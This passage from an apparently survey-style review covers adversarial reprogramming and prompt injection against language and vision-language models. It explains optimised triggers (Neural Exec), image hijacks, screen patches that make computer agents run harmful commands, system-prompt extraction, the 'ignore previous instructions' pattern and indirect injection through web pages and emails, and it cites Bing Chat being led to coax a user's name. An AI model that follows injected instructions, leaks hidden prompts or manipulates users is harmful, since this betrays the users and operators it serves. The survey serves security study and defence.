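| House numbers | 78.3 | 79.2 | 78.8 | 83.7 | 60.6 | 84.7 |
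| Average | 43.2 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 60.8 | 69.1 | 71.9 |

YORO and the trained layer both use a weighted sum of the labels' scores plus a constant, so YORO's 8-point lead must come from how it sets the weights, not from a more flexible output mapping. Much of the low accuracy in earlier work on visual reprogramming came from interpreting the outputs poorly.

Training the pattern afterwards improved results on only three of the 12 datasets, and nearly all of the gain came from traffic signs and house numbers. In 79% of the runs in this setting, the version with the untrained pattern did best on validation data. The tasks that still benefit from a trained pattern are also the ones that best fit the original idea of reprogramming.

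With CLIP and 16 pictures per class, YORO sorted flowers with 94.0% accuracy after 17 seconds of training. The next best method reached 91.8% after 6,562 seconds, though its results varied so much between runs that the gap in accuracy may be due to chance. Bayesian mapping reached 73.1% after 4,996 seconds. On satellite photographs, YORO scored 82.3% with the same CLIP model, while an earlier method reached 88.6%.

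### Permission, access and the choice of tasks

These methods use the same mathematics as in 2018, but the model's owner now takes part. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a company could keep one language model in memory, add each customer's learned embeddings to that customer's inputs, and process many customers' tasks together. Li and Liang propose a separate prefix for each user, which would also keep users' training data apart. In both designs, the owner runs the programs as a service, whereas Elsayed and colleagues had imagined attackers running them to steal computing time.

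Soft prompts also need more access than an ordinary customer has. An attacker who can only type text into a chatbot cannot submit an embedding that matches no word or set vectors at every layer, so they have to find real words, as AutoPrompt does. Image patterns don't need this extra access, because customers of an image service already choose the pixels they send.

Attackers and developers also have reasons to pick different tasks. Counting squares demonstrated the attack well because it had nothing to do with the classifier's purpose. Developers mostly choose tasks close to what the model can already do, such as judging film reviews, and prompts worked best on such tasks in the experiments of Petrov and colleagues. High scores on GLUE are therefore weak evidence that someone could make a language model perform an entirely unfamiliar task.

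Petrov and colleagues also conclude that if prompts can only bring out skills a model already has, then a prompt that makes a model misbehave shows that its safety training hid the unwanted skill without removing it. This argument depends on whether findings from one-layer sorting models hold for large models.

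## Optimised strings and images that redirect instruction-following models

Most prompt injections are sentences that people wrote by hand, such as an instruction hidden in a web page that a model has to translate. Researchers have also used computer searches to find words or pixels that make a frozen model drop its task, much as Elsayed and colleagues searched for a border that made a classifier count squares.

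### Neural Exec, a trigger for any instruction

Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, divide an injection into two parts. The *payload* is the attacker's instruction, in plain language. The *trigger* is the text around the payload that gets the model to treat it as an instruction rather than as part of the page. Earlier attackers wrote their triggers by hand, typically as an order to ignore the previous instructions, but Pasquini and colleagues computed theirs.

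Let $G(p)$ be the model's reply to a prompt $p$, $\alpha$ the payload, $T(\alpha)$ the payload with the trigger around it, and $\Sigma(\cdot)$ the application's own prompt, with a space for outside text. The attacker wants a single trigger for which

$$G\big(\Sigma(T(\alpha))\big)\equiv G(\alpha)$$

holds for every application prompt and every payload. The symbol $\equiv$ means that both replies carry out the payload, even if their wording differs. Suppose the payload asks for a safety measure for public transport, and the application asks for a translation of the page that contains it. The model should then describe a safety measure, just as it would if it had received the payload alone.

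The search uses the model's gradients to choose the trigger's tokens, so it requires white-box access. It does not require knowledge of the application's task. It also needs no hand-labelled examples, because it uses the model's own reply to the payload as the correct answer.

The team computed triggers for four open models: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and the larger Mixtral. Each trigger had 20 tokens, except OpenChat's, which had 40 because shorter ones worked poorly. The team tested each trigger on 100 combinations of prompt and payload not used in the search, and had a language model judge whether each reply carried out the payload. The triggers succeeded 87.5% of the time on average. On every model, the computed trigger was at least twice as effective as the best of seven handwritten ones.

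The 87.5% includes replies that carried out both the payload and the original task, so the model dropped its original task less than 87.5% of the time. The handwritten triggers had an advantage because they could use line breaks to set themselves apart from the surrounding text, while the computed ones had to fit on one line. But the search had tailored each computed trigger to its model, which gave those triggers an advantage over the general-purpose handwritten ones.

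The computed triggers look like gibberish, but people can use some of what makes them work to write triggers by hand. Many contain fragments that resemble computer code. A new trigger that the team wrote by hand from such patterns outperformed the seven older ones on all four models and on ChatGPT-4. A version adapted to the format of three of the models did about as well as the computed triggers.

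Blocking known triggers would not help much. Two searches that differed only in their random starting point found triggers that worked equally well on Mistral but shared only 5% of their tokens.

### Why a reusable trigger is closer to reprogramming

A string that always makes a model output the same sentence is the textual equivalent of the toaster sticker. With a Neural Exec trigger, the output depends on the payload, so the attacker can reuse the trigger months later with a new payload, even without knowing the right reply in advance. Like the border that makes a classifier count squares, the trigger is a fixed addition to the input that makes a frozen model compute a function the attacker chose.

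The border and the trigger differ in where the new task comes from. Elsayed and colleagues had to train a separate border for each task, because only the border specified the task. A Neural Exec trigger gets the model to follow the instruction in the payload, which describes the task in words. Because the model can already follow such descriptions, one trigger is enough for any number of tasks, but the attacker is limited to tasks that the model could do if someone asked.

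### What optimised text can force a model to do

Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, used gradient-based search to explore the range of behaviours a string can induce. They worked with white-box access, mainly on Llama 2 7B. One string made the model return a particular web address, and another made it promise a full refund. The model had also refused to repeat a harmless sequence of digits, calling it toxic, but a third string made it output the digits with a probability of 100%.

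In each of these examples, the attacker gains one output. Denial-of-service strings, which make the model write without stopping, waste the owner's computing time without giving the attacker a useful answer. Elsayed and colleagues instead imagined attackers who would steal computing time for their own use.

Geiping and colleagues found a string that makes a model repeat its system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gave it, whatever the prompt contains and even if it forbids disclosure. This attack makes the model compute a function, because the output changes with the hidden text. The attacker also learns something they did not know. However, the function is only copying, which the model could already do.

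The paper lists "(re)programming" among the strategies observed in its strings. There, the term refers to text that imitates program code and does not mean that the model has learned a new task. Geiping and colleagues trace many of their attacks to the code in language models' training data, an explanation consistent with the code-like fragments in the Neural Exec triggers.

Levi and Neumann (2024) tried a less conspicuous method in *Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications*. They started with a handwritten instruction to ignore all other instructions and print a certain sentence, then searched for ordinary words to insert into it. Often a single word was enough. The table shows how many of 35 system prompts each method overcame, for an offensive sentence and for a harmless one that the model had to reproduce exactly. The separators in the table are long rows of punctuation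 marks.

| Target and sentence | Instruction alone | With separators | With words chosen using T5 | With words chosen using Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, offensive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 2, harmless | 10 | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| Flan-T5, offensive | 3 | 21 | 14 | 16 |
| Flan-T5, harmless | 4 | 19 | 14 | 11 |

The inserted words were harder to spot than separators, but clearly less effective on Flan-T5. Levi and Neumann stress that words chosen with the help of a different model also worked, so the attacker does not need the target's weights. The search still appears to score each candidate by the target's own replies, which would make this a black-box attack rather than a transfer attack. They did not try inserting random words. If a model is already close to obeying the instruction, almost any disturbance might be enough to make it obey.

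Of these text attacks, the vocabulary attack is the least like reprogramming. It gives the attacker only one output, and usually under only one system prompt, because the search picks new words for each prompt.

### A sentiment classifier turned into a spam filter

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapt to them. One experiment measured success by accuracy on a new task, as studies of adversarial reprogramming do. One defence, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring outside text, to check whether that text has changed the model's goal.

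The application instructed the model to judge the sentiment of each text. The attacker could add only a fixed passage before the text. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write a passage that would make the target classify the texts as spam or normal messages instead. They also did the reverse, making a model instructed to detect spam judge sentiment. Accuracy was above 80% on both tasks, about the same as with no defence, and the detector missed the attack every time.

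The attacker here gains a function, because the same passage works on texts the attacker has never seen. But the passage is an instruction, in readable English, to look for spam, whereas the border in the 2018 experiments contained no description of squares or digits that a person could recognise.

### Images that set a model's behaviour

Many current models accept images as well as text. Pixels, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts, so an attacker who has the model's weights can adjust an image by gradient descent almost exactly as in the original 2018 attack.

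In a typical *vision-language model*, an encoder turns the image into vectors that the language model processes alongside its word embeddings. Whoever supplies the image therefore has some of the control that a soft prompt would give them.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, define the attacker's aim in nearly the same terms as reprogramming. Let $M(x,c)$ be the model's output for an image $x$ and a user's text $c$, and let $B$ be a function that gives the desired output for each text. The attacker looks for one image $\hat{x}$ such that

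$$M(\hat{x},c)\approx B(c)\quad\text{for every } c.$$

If $B$ is constant, the image forces the same output whatever the user writes. Otherwise, it makes the model compute a function of the user's text. Bailey and colleagues trained images of both kinds for LLaVA, an open model whose language part has 13 billion parameters, and tested them on 1,000 user requests not used in training. The first kind made LLaVA give a fixed sentence containing a web address. The second made it copy the user's text into a command that would email that text to the attacker.

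The table gives success rates in percent. In the first rows, the attacker could change each pixel value of an ordinary picture only by a limited amount, on a scale from 0 to 255. The patches are squares that the attacker controls completely.

| What the attacker could change | Fixed sentence | Copying the user's text |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by any amount | 100 | 100 |
| Every pixel, by up to 32 | 100 | 96 |
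| Every pixel, by up to 8 | 99 | 73 |
| Every pixel, by up to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed patch, 100 pixels wide | 100 | 92 |
| A fixed patch, 60 pixels wide | 95 | 4 |
| A moving patch, 160 pixels wide | 98 | 0 |
| Text only, 32 optimised tokens | 13.5 | 0 |

The copying function was harder to induce than the fixed sentence. A patch covering 7% of the picture was almost always enough for the sentence but almost never enough for copying. Part of this gap arises because copying requires a longer output with no mistakes in the command, and part because the output must respond to the user's text. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat success with one fixed sentence as evidence that an attacker could install a new task.

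Optimised text did much worse than images, but the strict scoring exaggerates how often it failed to produce the fixed sentence. Most replies contained the sentence followed by extra words, and Bailey and colleagues counted these as failures.

They also trained an image to have the same effect as a written prompt stating that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. They adjusted the image until the model's word probabilities resembled those that the prompt produced. With no limit on how much pixel values could change, the image made LLaVA answer 17 of 20 test questions as if the tower were in Rome, compared with all 20 for the written prompt. When asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber, combining the false location from the image with information about Rome that it had already learned. When pixel values could change by at most 8, only 1 of the 20 answers fitted the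 false location.

### Patches on a computer agent's screen

Some AI agents now operate computers. They take a screenshot, use a vision-language model to decide what to do next, and act through clicks, keystrokes or commands. An attacker may control part of the screen, for example through an advertisement or a picture on social media.

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, computed faint changes to such a region that make an agent carry out a harmful program. A patch could work with user requests and screen layouts it was not trained on. The attacker needs the model's weights and must choose the program in advance, so each patch produces only one output. That output can still do much more harm than a false sentence, because it acts on the user's computer.

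In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often the forced text leads to actual changes on the computer. They trained patches on each of five open models and ran 600 tests, combining 15 harmful goals, two web pages and four innocent tasks for each model. The model wrote the attacker's command in full in 84.5% of the tests. The agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the intended change, such as a deleted folder, took place in 20.3%. Counting only what the model wrote would therefore have overstated the rate of actual changes about fourfold.

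In some successful tests, the agent ran the attacker's command and then went back to the user's task, so the patch added to the task without replacing it. The tests favoured the attacker because each patch appeared in the same place on the same kind of page as in training.

### Do these inputs work on other models?

Most of these attacks use the target's weights. An attacker without them has to compute the input on an open model and hope it also works on the target.

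Early results on transferring images between models were poor. Bailey and colleagues found that an image trained on LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, and the reverse also failed. A single image trained on two models worked on them 99.8% and 80.6% of the time, but never on a third. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) extended the test to more than 40 open models, using *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to answer requests its safety training taught it to refuse. Images transferred little or not at all, even between models with the same image encoder or the same language model. Transfer to a chosen target improved only when the researchers trained an image on a group of models very similar to the target.

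*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes these transfer failures to the usual training loss, which targets exact words and so produces solutions that fit one model's peculiarities. The paper's method, UltraBreak, restricts the images it searches and rewards outputs with the right meaning. It transfers much better, so poor transfer was partly a fault of the early methods. Looser targets may help less with commands to an agent, which have to be exact, than with jailbreaks, which succeed with any reply that complies.

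Neural Exec triggers also transferred badly. The one computed for OpenChat did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of the three other open models. Starting the search from a handwritten trigger produced one that transferred better between open models, but still not to ChatGPT-4. The triggers survived further training of the model they were made for, so an attacker with a public model might be able to attack a company's private, fine-tuned version of it.

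*Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that uses a substitute model's internal activity, instead of gradients, to judge candidate texts. The paper reports that these texts worked in 49.6% of attempts when transferred across five models, and in 36.6% on kinds of task that the search had not covered.

### Hardened and commercial models

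Developers have trained models to resist injections. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes a method that cut the success rate of a set of fixed injections against Qwen3.6-27B from 100% to 0%. Attackers who optimise their injections against the trained model succeed far more often. Nasr and colleagues used an automated search over readable text and succeeded in 96% of agent tasks against a Meta-SecAlign model, compared with the 2% its developers had reported for fixed injections.

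In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommended searching over text directly. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude, to write and refine search algorithms, and its results partly overturn that judgement. The best algorithms forced Meta-SecAlign-70B to output one fixed word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The agents had developed these algorithms on smaller, unrelated models, so the search method transferred between models. Each attack used the target's own weights, so the strings themselves did not need to transfer.

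Keeping a model's weights secret does not protect it from attackers who search for a working prompt by querying the model. Nasr and colleagues' text search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro behind a commercial filter, although the attacker could see the filter's scores. In one comparison, people looking for injections by hand succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

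According to RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, a team that included Pasquini also used a Neural Exec trigger, together with a way past Apple's filters, to redirect the language model built into Apple's devices in 76 of 100 tests. RSAC told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. The result does not settle whether triggers transfer between models, because RSAC does not explain how the team obtained one for Apple's model, whose weights users cannot read, as far as RSAC could tell. The model is also small enough to run on a phone, so the test gives little indication of how the largest models would respond.

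## Plain-language instructions that replace a model's task

Training fixes an image classifier's task in its weights, so Elsayed and colleagues had to compute a border around the input image to make a classifier count squares. An instruction-following language model takes its task from its input. Its developer trains a network to predict the next token of ordinary text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but often doesn't do what the passage asks, so the developer then trains it on instructions paired with good responses. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people also compare several responses to the same instruction, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. When someone tells the trained model to translate a sentence, it translates the sentence instead of adding another in the same style.

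### Instructions and data in one sequence

A company can turn such a model into a grammar checker with one line of text. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to correct the text that follows to standard English, with a space for the user's input. If a user types "They was late", the company's software puts those words in the space and sends the model the instruction and the input as one sequence of tokens.

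The model uses all of these tokens to predict the next one. Nothing in the calculation reserves some tokens for commands and others for material to work on. An assistant that can read web pages or email adds text from third parties to the same sequence. If any of that text looks like an instruction, the model may follow it.

SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a command. Programmers prevent it by passing the command and the data to the database separately. In September 2022, the software developer Simon Willison wanted the same separation in GPT-3 but did not know how feasible it was. Chat models now receive markers showing whether each part of the input comes from the developer, the user or a tool. The markers are tokens like the rest of the input, so they help only if training has taught the model to treat the parts differently.

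### The first measurements of goal hijacking

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) gave the name *goal hijacking* to an attack that changes a prompt's goal to printing a particular phrase. The attacker is the application's user, who types an order into the space meant for data. Perez and Ribeiro took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and wrote a program, PromptInject, that assembles attacks from interchangeable parts. Each attack contains an order to ignore the application's instructions, the phrase to print, and sometimes a row of separating characters.

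They tested five versions of GPT-3. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| What varied | Setting | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the order | "Say" the phrase | 35.7 |
| | "Print" the phrase | 43.6 |
| | "Print", with capitals | 40.7 |
| Separating characters | None | 43.6 |
| | 4 | 52.2 |
| | 10 | 58.6 |
| | 20 | 56.4 |
| Phrase | Hostile | 58.6 |
| | Violent | 49.3 |
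| | Harmless | 70.0 |
| Model | Ada | 13.8 |
| | Babbage | 29.5 |
| | Curie | 23.8 |
| | Davinci, version 1 | 30.5 |
| | Davinci, version 2 | 58.6 |

The 58.6% figure appears three times, evidently because it belongs to one attack that the team altered one part at a time. Separators helped, but those with 20 characters worked no better than those with 10. The harmless phrase was the easiest to make the model print, so some of the failures probably occurred because the model avoided hostile text, not because it kept to its original task. Levi and Neumann later found the same difference when they added optimised words to similar instructions.

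Perez and Ribeiro conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. The largest increase in vulnerability they found was between two versions of Davinci, the largest model, so size alone doesn't explain the increase.

Sandoval and colleagues repeated the tests in a 2022 study, published in 2025, and reached the same conclusion, but their results support it poorly. They write that Davinci appeared four times as vulnerable as Ada. That ratio fits the earlier study's figures, but their own table lists 24% for Davinci and 26% for Ada.

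Their explanation is more convincing than their numbers. A model trained only to translate has no other skill that an injected instruction could exploit, so hijacking it is unlikely to work. GPT-2, which was poor at following instructions, tended to write something related to the attacker's order without carrying it out. Adversarial reprogramming doesn't require a model to have other skills or to follow instructions. It worked on ImageNet classifiers, which were trained for only one task and could not follow instructions.

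### A set phrase is not a new task

These hijacks are all targeted attacks, like the toaster sticker, because the attacker knows the output before submitting the input. To test for reprogramming, Perez and Ribeiro would have had to replace grammar correction with another task, such as sorting complaints by subject, and measure accuracy on new texts.

Their second attack, *prompt leaking*, makes the model reveal the application's hidden instructions. It comes closer because its output depends on something the attacker doesn't know. A plain order to print the instructions succeeded 2.9% of the time, while presenting the request as spell-checking raised the rate to 23.6%. But the attack only makes the model copy text, as in the system-prompt attack of Geiping and colleagues.

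Later definitions of goal hijacking are broader than the experiments behind them. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines it as redirecting a model towards a new goal, but describes the attacks as attempts to make the model print a target phrase. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) defines it as making a model carry out a goal different from its original one, but its example is also a request for a predetermined statement.

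The phrase experiments are still relevant to reprogramming because a model that prints the phrase has dropped its original task to follow another instruction, and the attacker could have written a more demanding one. The 2022 success rates are therefore reasonable evidence that a user could make a model abandon its original task, but they don't show how well it would do a new one. Nasr and colleagues measured this three years later with an injected passage that made a sentiment classifier detect spam with more than 80% accuracy.

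### Instructions planted in pages and emails

A user who makes a grammar checker print an insult is usually the only person who reads it. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) distinguishes this malicious user from a malicious third party, who feeds text to a model that an honest person is using. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the second kind of attack as *indirect prompt injection*. It works in four steps:

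1. The attacker writes an instruction into a web page, an email, a document or a comment in shared program code.
2. A user asks an assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary of the page.
3. The assistant's software retrieves the page and adds its text to the model's input.
4. The model follows the attacker's instruction while it answers the user.

Greshake and colleagues tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let it read whatever page the user had open. The team placed instructions in parts of their own local pages that a browser does not display. In one test, the instructions told the assistant to get the user to reveal their name, without suggesting how. The assistant asked about the user's work, learned that the user was a journalist, and later used the name to persuade the user to open a link.

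The researchers also built test applications with simulated tools for searching, reading and sending email, and storing notes. An injected email made one application forward the injection to everyone in the user's address book. Another fetched new instructions from a simulated attacker-controlled server. The researchers called this "reprogramming" the agent. A third saved part of the injection in its notes and followed it again in a later session.

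Several of these attacks give the model a task to perform, unlike the 2022 hijacks, which gave it a phrase to output. For example, an instruction to give wrong summaries produces different text for each page, which the attacker doesn't choose in advance. The team reports demonstrations but not success rates. The test applications used prepared content, and injections aimed at the coding assistant GitHub Copilot became much less effective inside larger programs.

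The attacker supplies only part of the input and may never see the output. The user reads the reply and usually suffers the harm, such as a stolen password or false information. If the assistant can send messages or delete files, the harmful output may be an action instead of text that someone reads. In the threat that Elsayed and colleagues imagined, the attacker supplied the whole input and used the answer, and the model's owner suffered the loss. Customers who use a company's chatbot for their own tasks are closer to that threat.

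### Training models to rank their instructions

Sandoval and colleagues tried an early defence that puts tags around the user's text and trains the model not to follow instructions inside them. They fine-tuned three small GPT-3 models on examples of translation, grammar correction, sentiment analysis and summarization. In one example, the user's text contained a hijacking order, and the correct response was to fix the order's grammar. The hijacking rate fell from 18–31% to zero. But the tests used the same kind of order as that example, so the result is weak evidence that the defence works against attacks with new wording.

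*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) extended the idea to several sources. It compares existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. It proposes training a model to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. The first version ranked sources in three levels and used artificial examples of such conflicts to train GPT-3.5.

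*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level instruction hierarchy. Its training loss accounts for how serious a violation is, on the reasoning that overriding a platform's safety rules is worse than overriding a low-ranked instruction.

A learned ranking of sources depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once software labels a text as privileged, the model gives it more influence, because training rewarded the model for doing so. An attacker can exploit this by imitating the markers of a higher-ranked source inside a web page, and faulty software can wrongly label text as privileged even without an attacker.

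OpenAI's test results suggest that ranking instructions works much better against users than against third parties. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from an automated attacker trained by OpenAI in August 2026. Instructions hidden in emails, files and other tool content succeeded 3.77% of the time. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so the ratio between these rates is not a precise measure. A plausible reason for the gap is that an agent can't disregard third-party content, because it needs the information there and the user may have asked it to follow the steps in a document.

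### Success rates in a public competition

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a large public competition for handwritten injections held by the security company Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. In each scenario, the attacker filled in one passage, such as the body of an email, to try to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

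The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include failed attempts by beginners, which makes the models look safer. But the attackers saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action they needed, advantages real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

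A model can have a low attack success rate per attempt and still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They also succeeded against a 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection.

The competition provides little evidence that more capable models are easier to hijack. Models that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge were hijacked slightly less often, but the correlation was not statistically significant. The developer and its training methods mattered more. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark on which 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, found no consistent trend with capability either. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs on GPT-5, 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the small GPT-5 Nano.

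Attacks that worked on robust models also tended to work on other models, whereas optimised images and triggers mostly failed on models they were not made for. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 44 collected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, and the attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the collected attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

### The newest models

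Gray Swan turned the competition's most transferable attacks into a benchmark, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from September. The table shows the estimated percent chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
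| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another developer, and most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special protections against injection. Other filters passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, but this made no noticeable difference to Fable 5.1's success rate.

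These are old attacks replayed on new models, and the results depend heavily on which attacks are chosen. The Decoder reported an earlier result of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, less than half the September figure. Between the two results, Anthropic added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its reported results and changed which filters were active. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives another reason for caution, from a separate Gray Swan test in which an AI attacker writes new injections for 85 recorded agent sessions. Gray Swan trained that attacker against Claude models, so it may be less effective against others.

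Agents that operate a computer through its screen have been harder to protect. In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Ten independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would have passed 78.6%, so some situations must have been easy to attack while others withstood every attempt. Fable 5.1 has the same weakness to a lesser degree, with attacks succeeding 4.1% of the time after 15 attempts on graphical tasks and 0.3% on coding.

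Low rates in finished products also depend on filters outside the model. In May 2026, attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reports a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5. But it also reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Small rates still matter because attackers can easily repeat an attack. At 0.1% per attempt, an email that reaches a thousand assistants would succeed about once on average.

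### What the attacker had to supply

Perez and Ribeiro described their inputs as simple and handcrafted, and thought people with little skill could use them. Greshake and colleagues noted that injection takes less technical skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. The competitors in Gray Swan's arena worked without gradients or access to the weights. They wrote a passage, read the agent's response and revised the passage.

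The competitors also needed no labelled examples, because a written instruction describes the task. They did not need an output mapping either, since the model replies in ordinary language or carries out the action directly.

The competitors still had to search for injections that worked, making about 31 attempts per success overall and about 200 per success against Claude Opus 4.5. By comparison, Tsai and colleagues had used about 24,000 queries to train one program for a commercial image filter. Once someone has found a good injection, others may need even less effort. One handwritten template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording, though a single competitor wrote every version.

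## Deployed models used for work their owners did not offer

The first danger Elsayed and colleagues listed was that an attacker could use someone else's model for free computing. They compared reprogramming to a 2001 experiment in what a University of Notre Dame team called parasitic computing. The team made web servers on three continents work on a logic problem without their owners' knowledge. It sent only messages of a kind that servers have to process anyway, so it did not need to break in.

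### Making web servers do arithmetic

*Anatomy of a Parasitic Computer* (Freeh, 2002) gives an insider's account of the method, which relies on the checksum, a number that accompanies every message sent under TCP, one of the internet's standard protocols. The sender treats the message as a series of numbers, adds them up and includes the total in coded form. The receiving computer repeats the addition and, if the totals differ, discards the message as damaged without replying. If they match, it passes the message to the web server program, which has to reply even to a meaningless request, usually with an error message.

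The parasite sends a message containing two numbers, $a$ and $b$, but gives it the checksum for a third number, $c$. The receiving computer replies if and only if $a+b=c$.

Suppose the problem is to find four values, each 0 or 1, such that exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1 and both $x_3$ and $x_4$ are 1. The attack works as follows:

1. The parasite translates the conditions into sums: $x_1+x_2$ must be 1, and $x_3+x_4$ must be 2. These sums fix the checksum before anyone knows the solution.
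2. It writes one message for each of the 16 possible sets of values, with $x_1$ and $x_3$ packed into one number and $x_2$ and $x_4$ into another.
3. The server adds the two numbers to check the message. For the values 1, 0, 1, 1, the sums are 1 and 2, so the server replies. For 1, 1, 1, 1, they are 2 and 2, so it discards the message.
4. The parasite notes which messages got a reply.

The team's test had 16 variables, which gave 65,536 possible sets of values. The problem was easy because no variable appeared in more than one condition, so a person could have solved it on paper, one pair at a time. The team's approach extends to harder problems.

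A lost message looks the same as a wrong answer because neither gets a reply. In the team's tests, the share of correct solutions that got no reply ranged from about 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 17,000, depending on the server. Freeh suggests asking the same question several times.

In the experiment, the parasite had to build and send a whole message to get one addition and one comparison out of a server, and Freeh puts the overhead at several hundred times the benefit. He doubted that a cleverer version could extract more work from the checksum, because the function is too simple, but many people thought that some other protocol might be worth exploiting. Owners could not switch the checksum off, because their servers need it to communicate, but the team developed rules for detecting parasites.

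A *weird machine* is a system in which carefully crafted inputs make the existing parts carry out computations the designers never intended. Elsayed and colleagues saw reprogrammed networks as an example.

### Does it pay to steal a classifier's work?

Stealing computation makes sense only if the target does work the attacker values, the attacker spends less than that work is worth, and there is no cheap alternative.

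A finished adversarial program works much better than the checksum trick because the target model does nearly all the computation. But reading a handwritten digit is not worth much, and the attacker must first pay to train the program.

Training an adversarial program took a lot of computation in 2018. Each program that made an Inception network count squares was trained on about 20 million pictures. Computing a gradient through a frozen network takes roughly as much work again as running it forwards, so the training took about as much computation as 40 million ordinary classifications. For CIFAR-10, the settings that Elsayed and colleagues list come to 90 million pictures for each Inception network, or about 180 million classifications. An attacker would have to classify that many photographs on the victim's network to recover the computation spent on training, and about a third of the answers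 would be wrong. Nobody was trying to save computing time in these experiments, and Englert and Lazić later trained digit programs on about a million pictures, but an attacker would still need about two million stolen classifications to recover that computation.

Training through queries moves the work to the victim's computers, but a commercial service charges for it. Tsai and colleagues paid Clarifai about $23 for some 24,000 queries, or a tenth of a cent each, and would have paid the same rate for every new brain scan. An attacker who got all the queries free would still use the first 24,000 for training, and the next 24,000 would be worth about $23.

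The biggest problem for the argument is that attackers have easier alternatives. Someone who wants to solve captchas could train a small classifier on the same examples that an adversarial program would need, or adapt one of the many image networks that anyone can download. The programs that ran on live services were research demonstrations, so they are evidence that the attack is possible but not that anyone would profit from it.

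The argument is stronger when the attacker could not reproduce the model's abilities cheaply and can write the program for free. Customer-service chatbots built on large language models meet both conditions.

### Shop assistants that write code

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, found that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT and would discuss subjects other than cars. The Autopian described screenshots of it explaining how to write Python scripts that solve the equations of fluid flow. According to The Deep Dive's *A Car Dealership in California Is Using ChatGPT for Customer Support*, one user promoted it as a way to avoid paying $20 a month for a ChatGPT subscription.

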